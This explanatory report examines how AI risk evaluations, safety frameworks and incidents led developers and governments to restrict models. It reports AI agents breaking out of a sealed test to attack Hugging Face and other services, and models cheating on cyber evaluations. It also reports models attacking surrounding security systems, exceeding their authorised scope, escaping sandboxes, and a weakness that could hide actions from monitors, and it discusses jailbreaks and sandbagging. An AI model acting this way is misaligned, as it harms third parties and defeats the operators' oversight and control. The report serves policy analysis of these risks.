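# How catastrophic-risk assessments of AI influence restriction and competition

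## What do AI risk evaluators produce, and who acts on it?

AI risk evaluators test advanced AI models, or investigate how they have behaved, to judge how much harm they could do. They assess large harms: attacks on computer networks that people depend on, help with biological or chemical weapons, and AI systems acting outside their operators' control. Evaluators work in the companies that build the models, government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial testing firms. Most of the field is only a few years old. Britain founded its testing body, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in November 2023, and ten other countries have since set up something similar, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

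The testing is meant to inform decisions. A developer that learns its model can break into networks might delay the release, and a government might restrict it. Either might instead try to get there first because it expects a rival to have the same capability soon. It is hard to establish which of these happens and whether the finding influenced it, partly because "risk assessment" covers several quite different products.

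### What evaluators produce

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI, its counterpart in the US Commerce Department, jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models.

A safeguard test checks whether anything stops users from getting a model to do the dangerous things it is capable of. The usual way around a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. In February 2026 UK AISI described an automated technique for jailbreaking the best-defended systems. The jailbreaks it produces are universal, meaning they work across many kinds of request. That October UK AISI tested a different protection, removing hazardous material from the training data of downloadable protein models. The filtering worked and did little collateral damage, but further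 training by whoever downloads the model might undo it.

Evaluators sometimes investigate incidents that have already happened. In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) were taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators could reconstruct in a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another non-profit. The investigation found that roughly 700 agents had attacked, when people had previously believed it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.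 OpenAI could redact the text. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it cut nothing important to their conclusions, but outsiders cannot check this. The Decoder reported that METR wants such work to become routine, with companies logging every incident and independent researchers investigating the worst, or at least reviewing the company's own inquiry.

Developers also assess their own models. They publish their test results in a system card, a document released alongside a new model, which often also includes results from outsiders the company invited to test it. OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 included an early test, by the group that later became METR, of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources unaided. It could not. The larger developers have since written safety frameworks, which are policies that tie measured dangers to required protections.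 Each company sets its own thresholds, the levels at which it has promised to act, then runs the tests and judges whether a model has reached them. It usually reports the conclusion in the system card or a separate risk report.

Commercial testers supply expertise to both sides. One of them, Irregular, worked with UK AISI on how much computing power a hacking test should allow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the British testing firms.

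Finally, survey researchers and forecasting groups produce assessments that involve no model, by asking people how likely a given catastrophe is and publishing the aggregate.

### Who receives the findings, and who can compel anything

A developer that lets evaluators in before release can act on their findings immediately or ignore them. Governments are in a weaker position than one might expect. UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and its access proved fragile in September 2026. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers that month to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The testers regained access after 17 days.

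The American centre also works by agreement with developers. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them of unreleased models. It listed the agreements' purposes as information-sharing, "voluntary product improvements" and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities and international competition in AI. Officials from several agencies see the results through a joint task force. By November 2026 the centre, renamed CAISSI (Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), had stopped publishing its research,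 according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which also reported worries about its independence from the White House.

Of the bodies that receive AI risk evaluations, the European Commission is the one with formal powers written for acting on them. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can also restrict a model's market access and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

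The European Commission's AI Office has so far mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, conceded that companies had reported incidents but that her office lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal investigations in December or January, while a Commission spokesperson said the Commission had sent only information requests.

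This division of labour is awkward because the British and American institutes, which have completed dozens of evaluations, depend on the companies' consent, while the office that can fine a company was still working out how many incidents there had been.

### From a test score to a risk

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to a limited group because of its hacking ability. The British institute AISI published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its evaluators first ran capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these exercises test one skill at a time, and a real intrusion chains dozens of steps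 together. So the institute had built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

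AISI's result of "3 of 10" is a measurement. "There is a 5% chance of a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack by 2030" would be an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and "Anthropic should not release this model" would be a recommendation. People move from one to the next within a sentence, but each step needs its own premises. AISI's post draws one limited inference from its measurement, that the model is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has gained access to the network. It gives no probability of catastrophe, and it recommends that ordinary organisations install security updates, control who has access and keep logs.

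The figure is imprecise because ten attempts is a small sample. A 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The rate also depends on how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) the model can use. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, found that performance was still rising at the cap, and expected it to keep rising with more. A month later AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", that the earlier version had failed to solve. Cheating can also inflate the results. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to read the record of an attempt before counting it as evidence of skill.

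Suppose, though, that 30% is exactly right. To get from there to a risk, a reader has to supply several more quantities. A crude way to write it down is

expected catastrophes per year = A × g × e × p × c

where A is the number of serious attempts that malicious people make in a year, g the share in which they get the model to cooperate, e the share in which they gain a foothold in the target network, p the chance that the model then takes the network over, and c the chance that a takeover causes harm on a catastrophic scale. AISI measured p, on a network without defenders. Its evaluators told the model to attack and gave it network access, which amounts to setting g and e to one. A and c were outside the test altogether.

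The probability p that an attempt succeeds depends partly on the defenders. The simulated network had no security staff watching it and little of the defensive software a company would normally run, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Alarms also matter when an attacker tries repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. That is alarming if failed attempts have no consequences, but on a monitored network the first failure may alert people who would block the other nine.

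Safeguards affect g. According to NIST, developers often give the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards to find out what the models can do at their worst. That is the right way to test capability, but the results describe a model that most attackers cannot get. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get the same capabilities from the protected model, and universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems suggest that a skilled attacker can get many of them.

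AISI's result is compatible with very different rates of catastrophe, as two sets of invented numbers show. With 1,000 serious attempts a year, the formula gives one catastrophe in about 130,000 years if the model cooperates in 5% of attempts, attackers gain a foothold in 5% of those, defences cut the takeover rate to 3%, and one takeover in 10,000 is catastrophic. It gives more than one catastrophe a year if those shares are instead 90%, 50%, 30% and one in 100.

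Experience can rule out some of the range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics argue that another model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks but led to no cyber catastrophe after its launch. This is fair evidence against the highest values but only weak evidence against lower ones, because even if catastrophes happened once a year on average, any given two months would have about an 85% chance of passing without one.

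### Asking for the probability directly

The alternative to using a model is to ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the spread of everyone's answers and the reasons for them, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 risks, experts who claimed relevant knowledge divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

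The average expert estimated a 21% chance of a catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and a 12% chance if they took "pragmatic" precautions.

Policymakers want these numbers, and AISI did not supply them. But each expert has privately filled in every quantity in the formula above, so nobody can see which one most affects the answer. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm, and different sets of precautions. They describe the averages as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They also warn that people who volunteer for surveys of AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that domain experts tend to put higher odds on extreme outcomes than practised forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a much worse event,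 about 800 million deaths, at 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The definition of catastrophe matters a great deal. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage, so a very costly cyberattack that killed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study but fall far short of the tournaments' definition.

A probability, even a good one, also does not settle what to do. Saeri and colleagues recommend regulation, liability and mandatory insurance because many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But they say they did not ask which precautions would work or what those would cost. Someone could therefore accept the 21% and still reject the recommendation, without contradiction, if they thought regulation useless.

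### What counts as a response, and as influence

A restrictive response to a risk finding is a decision to delay, limit, withdraw or regulate a model. A competitive response is a decision to develop faster, loosen limits or deny a rival access. The same test result can lead to either. An official who reads that Kimi K3 trails American models at hacking might worry less about Chinese misuse, or might conclude that America has a lead worth protecting.

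In both definitions, "because" can cover several kinds of influence. *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), by the American sociologist Carol Weiss, lists seven ways research informs policy, which later writers have mostly condensed to three. Instrumental use means basing a decision on a finding. For example, a hospital's managers might read AISI's post and bring forward their security updates. Conceptual use changes how people understand a problem, perhaps years before any decision. An official who had thought of AI hacking as better-written scam emails might start to consider AI taking over whole networks without human direction. Symbolic use means citing a finding to justify a decision already made. A minister who had settled on an export ban for trade reasons might then cite the "3 of 10" result in a speech.

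Instrumental and symbolic use look the same from outside, because in both cases a decision follows a finding and a press release mentions both. The use is instrumental only if the finding influenced the decision, meaning that the decision would have differed in content, severity or timing without it.

The dates of the European requests don't establish that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack influenced them. The AI Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers took effect and two days before METR published the investigation on 26 August 2026. Virkkunen told ECO that those requests concerned companies' general duties, such as using outside experts to test very capable models, so it seems the office would have sent them anyway. The investigation is more likely to have influenced the Commission's November questions to OpenAI about escaped agents, since these covered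 how many incidents had occurred and which of them were in Europe. But OpenAI had already disclosed the break-in in July. The incident very probably changed what the Commission asked, but the dates don't show whether the investigation changed anything further.

Better evidence would be a record of what the decision-makers intended before they saw the result, a threshold they had committed to in advance, or a similar model that got a different result and that they treated differently. Publication dates can also hide an evaluation's influence. Evaluators often test a model weeks before release and publish afterwards, so a finding may have shaped a decision that appears to precede it. A developer that knows a test is coming may also fix the problem first, in which case the evaluators have had an effect without producing an alarming finding.

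## When does a test result make a developer hold back?

A developer commits to thresholds in its safety framework before it sees a model's test results. Frameworks differ between companies, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features they share, including conditions for halting development and an intention to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities.

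### From threshold to signature

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research. In each, OpenAI looks for a route to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering process without people once connected to the equipment.

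OpenAI's testers try to bring out the most a model can do, both during development and before release. If a model performs badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, the testers must either find a method that gets around the problem or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's abilities.

Someone then has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and this is the least precise part of the procedure. Thresholds are described in words, so a numerical test result can't directly show whether a model has reached one. No particular score on a biology exam amounts to "meaningful" help for a novice, for example, so OpenAI treats a high score as a sign that a model may have reached a threshold and weighs it alongside expert opinion.

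That decision determines which protections the model needs. At High, OpenAI must have adequate security during development and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model. At Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out which protections would be good enough at Critical, so under the framework it was to "halt further development" until it had.

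The last step is approval. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across OpenAI recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Anthropic's arrangements are similar. They give outsiders somewhat more of a role, but both companies still make the judgement themselves. In 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 around published risk reports. If Anthropic proceeds partly because a model adds little to existing dangers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the report, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an external review and veto the choice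 of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of policy updates.

### When not knowing is enough

Anthropic's 2025 policy could require stronger protections before tests showed that a model was dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had to apply the higher level of protection if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. OpenAI acted on a similar principle in August 2026, when it tightened controls on a model because it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

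The difference between the two rules is easiest to see with a numerical threshold, although real frameworks rarely have one. Let T be the threshold, x the test result and m the margin of error. A company that waits for a positive finding acts when

x − m > T

and a company that follows the precautionary rule acts when

x + m > T.

A larger margin of error makes the first condition harder to meet and the second easier. Suppose T is a 50% success rate on a simulated attack. In the British test described above, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, which gave a range of about 7% to 65% for its true success rate. The company waiting for a positive finding would do nothing, since most of that range lies below 50%, but the precautionary company would restrict the model, since some of it lies above. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would have narrowed to about 21% to 40%,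 and neither company would have acted. The precautionary company could therefore restrict the same model after 10 attempts but not after 100.

The precautionary rule gives a company that wants to release quickly a reason to pay for a better test. Under the first rule, the same company benefits from a short and sloppy test, because such a test seldom proves anything.

The rule will also lead to more restrictions over time, even where the danger has not increased. Developers will find it harder to rule out dangerous abilities as models improve, because a test can't establish an upper limit on a model's ability once the model gets everything right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then had to build a harder set from recently disclosed flaws because it worried that Astra had seen the originals in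 training.

The wording is also a problem because nobody can rule anything out completely. A company that applies the rule must treat some probability as low enough to disregard, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives one in these passages. Two companies with the same rule and the same result could therefore act differently. OpenAI no longer makes its decision to prepare depend on the test. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company described planning as though each new model could reach High in hacking.

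### Five models that developers restricted

| Model | Finding | Who made it | Action | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Not clearly below the threshold for help with weapons | Anthropic | Release with ASL-3 protections | From launch, removable if later tests cleared the model |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | High in biology, as a precaution | OpenAI | Release with the safeguards High requires | From launch |
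| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Strong hacking ability | Anthropic, with separate tests by UK AISI | Release to a limited group through Project Glasswing | From launch |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Possibly Critical in hacking on 7 August, Critical on 1 September | OpenAI | Delay to parts of development and release, then limits on hacking functions | Several weeks' delay, with limits from launch |
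| GPT-6.1 Astra (autumn 2026) | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI | No release in October as planned | Still on hold on 18 November |

In the first two cases the developer released the model and held back only some of its answers. Under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), Anthropic uses filters to screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model against theft. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy something as large as a model. Anthropic designed the filters to counter universal jailbreaks and long chains of weapons-related help, not to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

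Anthropic determined that Claude Sonnet 3.7, its previous model, did not need ASL-3 protections and released it under the lower standard. It could not determine the same for Opus 4, which it released under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company was already preparing the protections because it expected some model to need them soon. The failure to clear Opus 4 therefore seems to have determined when the protections arrived, after Anthropic had already decided to build them. Anthropic also described the launch as a "proactive" choice, although its policy made the protections compulsory for a model it could not clear. That makes it hard to know how much the rule itself influenced the decision.

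The ChatGPT agent case is weaker evidence. ChatGPT agent was an assistant that could carry out tasks on the web by itself. In June 2025, a month before its launch, OpenAI had set out stronger safeguards because its models were approaching High in biology, as it recalls in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The rating then made those safeguards mandatory for a particular product. Perhaps OpenAI would have used them anyway, and there is no similar product with a lower rating to compare it with. (Whether either company's worry about biology was accurate is a separate matter, taken up later.)

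Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Limiting the release was a larger step than applying the ASL-3 measures of 2025, which addressed weapons and not hacking. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, did worse on the British simulated attack, and Anthropic put it on general sale. Anthropic restricted the model that was better at hacking, as one would expect if the test result mattered. But OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. If sceptics are right that it matched Mythos Preview, the result did not determine the response, and Anthropic's own judgement or commercial position explains the difference.

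### The Critical finding

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case, and the only one in which a developer reached the threshold where its own framework called for a halt. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI defined this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. It had published that definition in April 2025, sixteen months earlier, so it did not invent the threshold to justify a delay.

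On 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the definition. Experts had tested it on a well-defended browser and operating system, and it had found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. Before release, it trained the model to refuse more requests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It warned that the safeguards might also block ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to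 Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI arguably complied with its framework, since the halt was due to last only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that this exit condition is circular because OpenAI sets the standard and then decides whether it has met it. OpenAI has never published the standard, so it could follow the process perfectly without outsiders learning anything. The post recommends that companies publish their criteria before they rate a model.

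The objection is mostly right. On 18 August, ten days before it restarted its largest training run, OpenAI described tighter requirements for training. But it set out the risks that Critical safeguards must cover in the same post where it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. Readers can see that 91.5% is better than 59%, but they can't tell whether OpenAI needed 90% or 99%.

The effects of the finding are also hard to separate from those of the Hugging Face breach a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names both as reasons for slowing down, but the monitoring rules allow a rough division. OpenAI now monitors training and evaluations that involve tool use for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It extended monitoring to all tool use only for Astra, on the day it decided the model might be Critical, so the finding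 very probably prompted that extension. OpenAI attributes the two-week stop in training that summer mainly to the breach.

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, cites Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

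OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks hard enough to encourage cheating, with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Astra never tried, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of the tests. OpenAI released Astra, which it had rated Critical but considered well-behaved, and then withheld a successor that misbehaved. This makes sense if OpenAI thinks it can manage a capability by controlling who uses it, but that a model that ignores its limits is a problem with any user. Of the five cases, this is the strongest evidence that a test reversed a decision, because OpenAI had planned to release the successor and then dropped the plan. The timing weakens the inference a little, since another of OpenAI's agents had escaped its restrictions only days before.

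### When the harm has already happened

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, because it meant the models to stay inside a sealed environment. The models also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI later tested the safeguards it uses in its products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. This is only partly reassuring, because developers learn the most about a model's abilities from tests without safeguards, and those tests are also among the most hazardous things they do with it.

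OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this important stage of training, a model tries tasks and the training process rewards success. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models need.

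METR and Redwood Research published their investigation on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report. The two-week pause had already ended, and the big run restarted two days later, so publication cannot have caused the first pause and did not visibly prolong the hold on the big run. OpenAI may have known the main findings earlier, however.

OpenAI had recognized the general danger before July, and some specific signs of it had appeared. The *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 warned that models able to get past sandboxing and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. But its requirements for models rated High in hacking, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, focused on release and large-scale internal use. A test run was not clearly either, and OpenAI did not monitor all runs with tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*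 (2026) reports that more specific signs appeared weeks before the breach. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The qualification is fair. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar signals proved harmless, and a company that stopped for every odd log entry could not train models. Still, the comparison is close to direct, because the same company carried on after warnings and stopped after a breach.

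Developers may well react more strongly to a containment breach than to a worrying test score partly because people discount danger until it hurts someone, but a breach also carries information that a capability test lacks. It shows that several of the conditions needed for a model to cause harm were met at once, and that the containment everyone had relied on failed. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its containment is bad, failing in one run out of 100, and a 99% chance that it is good, failing in one run out of 10,000. If it then sees one failure in 100 runs, it should raise its estimate that the containment is bad from 1% to about 27%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a careful company could reasonably react far more strongly to one breach than to a long series of worrying scores.

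The events of September fit this explanation better than one based on the size of the harm. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. This was much less serious than breaking into five services, yet OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models altogether, which was at least as broad as its response in August. Its repairs after July had evidently missed something, and OpenAI did not know how much they had missed.

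Business Standard reports that OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents search its own research systems for weaknesses, and that they found some in nearly every service that still had an outside connection. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, though OpenAI found no easy way for them to do so while hiding from its monitors. In principle, the company could have run the same exercise before July and learned of the weaknesses without suffering a breach.

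The September pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI disclosed that training had resumed three weeks later, on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has kept one restriction, training its frontier models without live internet access, which it says will remain until it has adequate safeguards. METR and Redwood reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

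OpenAI has also changed its rules, which may matter more than either pause. It began rewriting its framework in August, citing both the breach and the Astra finding, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and again before release. These rules apply to models that have not yet harmed anyone, so if OpenAI keeps to them, the breach will have made it more responsive to predicted harm.

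An incident also draws in outside parties that a test score would not. In November California sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI then announced that it would give METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators deep access to its internal models and systems, partly to honour commitments it had made to the White House.

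On this record, OpenAI has been more willing to stop training over harm already done than over predicted harm. Predictions have mostly changed the terms on which it releases a model. But nearly all of the evidence on pauses comes from one company over about three months, and that company chose what to publish. The table has a similar bias, because it contains only models that a developer restricted. A fair estimate of how often alarming results lead to restraint would also have to count the alarming results that led to none, and developers have little reason to publicize those.

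Anthropic may be an exception. It delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that it had decided to do so independently of any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If a risk assessment prompted the delay, it would be the clearest case so far of a developer slowing its training because of harm that had not yet happened. OpenAI has said that its September pause hurt its competitive position, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, and now wants common standards so that more cautious developers don't fall behind.

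## Why was Claude Fable 5 taken offline in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government restricted the release of a leading AI model for the first time. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days, and Claude Mythos 5, a less protected version. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials acted after Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But some officials had reportedly already lost trust in Anthropic over who could use its hacking models, which probably explains much of why the response was so severe.

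### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Fable 5, the public version, classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic removed the safeguards against hacking from Mythos 5 and offered it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders.

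According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. But when Anthropic launched the models on 9 June, it disclosed that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief period of testing, and warned that it was probably impossible to rule such jailbreaks out.

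Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of the safeguards and told Anthropic. The fullest account of what followed, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), relies mostly on unnamed sources. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

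Bessent met other senior officials on 12 June, including the White House chief of staff and the national cyber director, and they then telephoned Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls and argued that officials had misunderstood a limited problem, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays Politico's reporting. Fortune (2026), also citing Politico, reports that Bessent told Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

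Accounts of those hours conflict, and nearly all come from anonymous sources. A senior White House official claimed to have spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Another told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A person familiar with Anthropic's position said that nobody begged or even asked, and that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without providing details of the threat. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to reach because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic calls "absolutely false".

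The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time. By 10 pm both models were offline.

### How using a model became an export

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on export-control law. In his letter, he told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter.

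Commerce used an "is informed" letter, with which it can require a single company to get a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. As *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains, Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

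The order also covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If an American company shows controlled technology to a French engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule exempts citizens and permanent residents but not people on temporary work visas, so the order covered some of Anthropic's employees.

To obey the order and keep the models running, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality, which it had no reliable way to check in real time. Many people also use Anthropic's models through software that other companies have built on them, and according to Mondaq, the controls could apply to those users too. One Canadian employee at an American customer could have put Anthropic in breach, so shutting everyone out was the only safe way to comply that evening.

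The export order was an odd remedy for a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, all Americans, including criminals, would have kept access to Fable 5 with the bypass still open. The order makes more sense if officials were mainly worried about foreign states. CyberScoop reports that they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. Officials may also have chosen export law because it was the quickest power available, since President Trump's 2 June order on pre-release testing had set up only a voluntary scheme.

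It is doubtful that the law gave Commerce this power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of a technology, while a user of Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its code or its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough to release it. Lutnick also cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners from every country.

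Commerce's best reply is probably based on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Giving a rival access might then amount to handing over the technology gradually, and Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories distill models this way. Rozenshtein finds the government's position at least plausible for a different reason, because the rules define technology to include information needed to develop controlled items, and that might cover some of the model's answers about cyberattacks. But he also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

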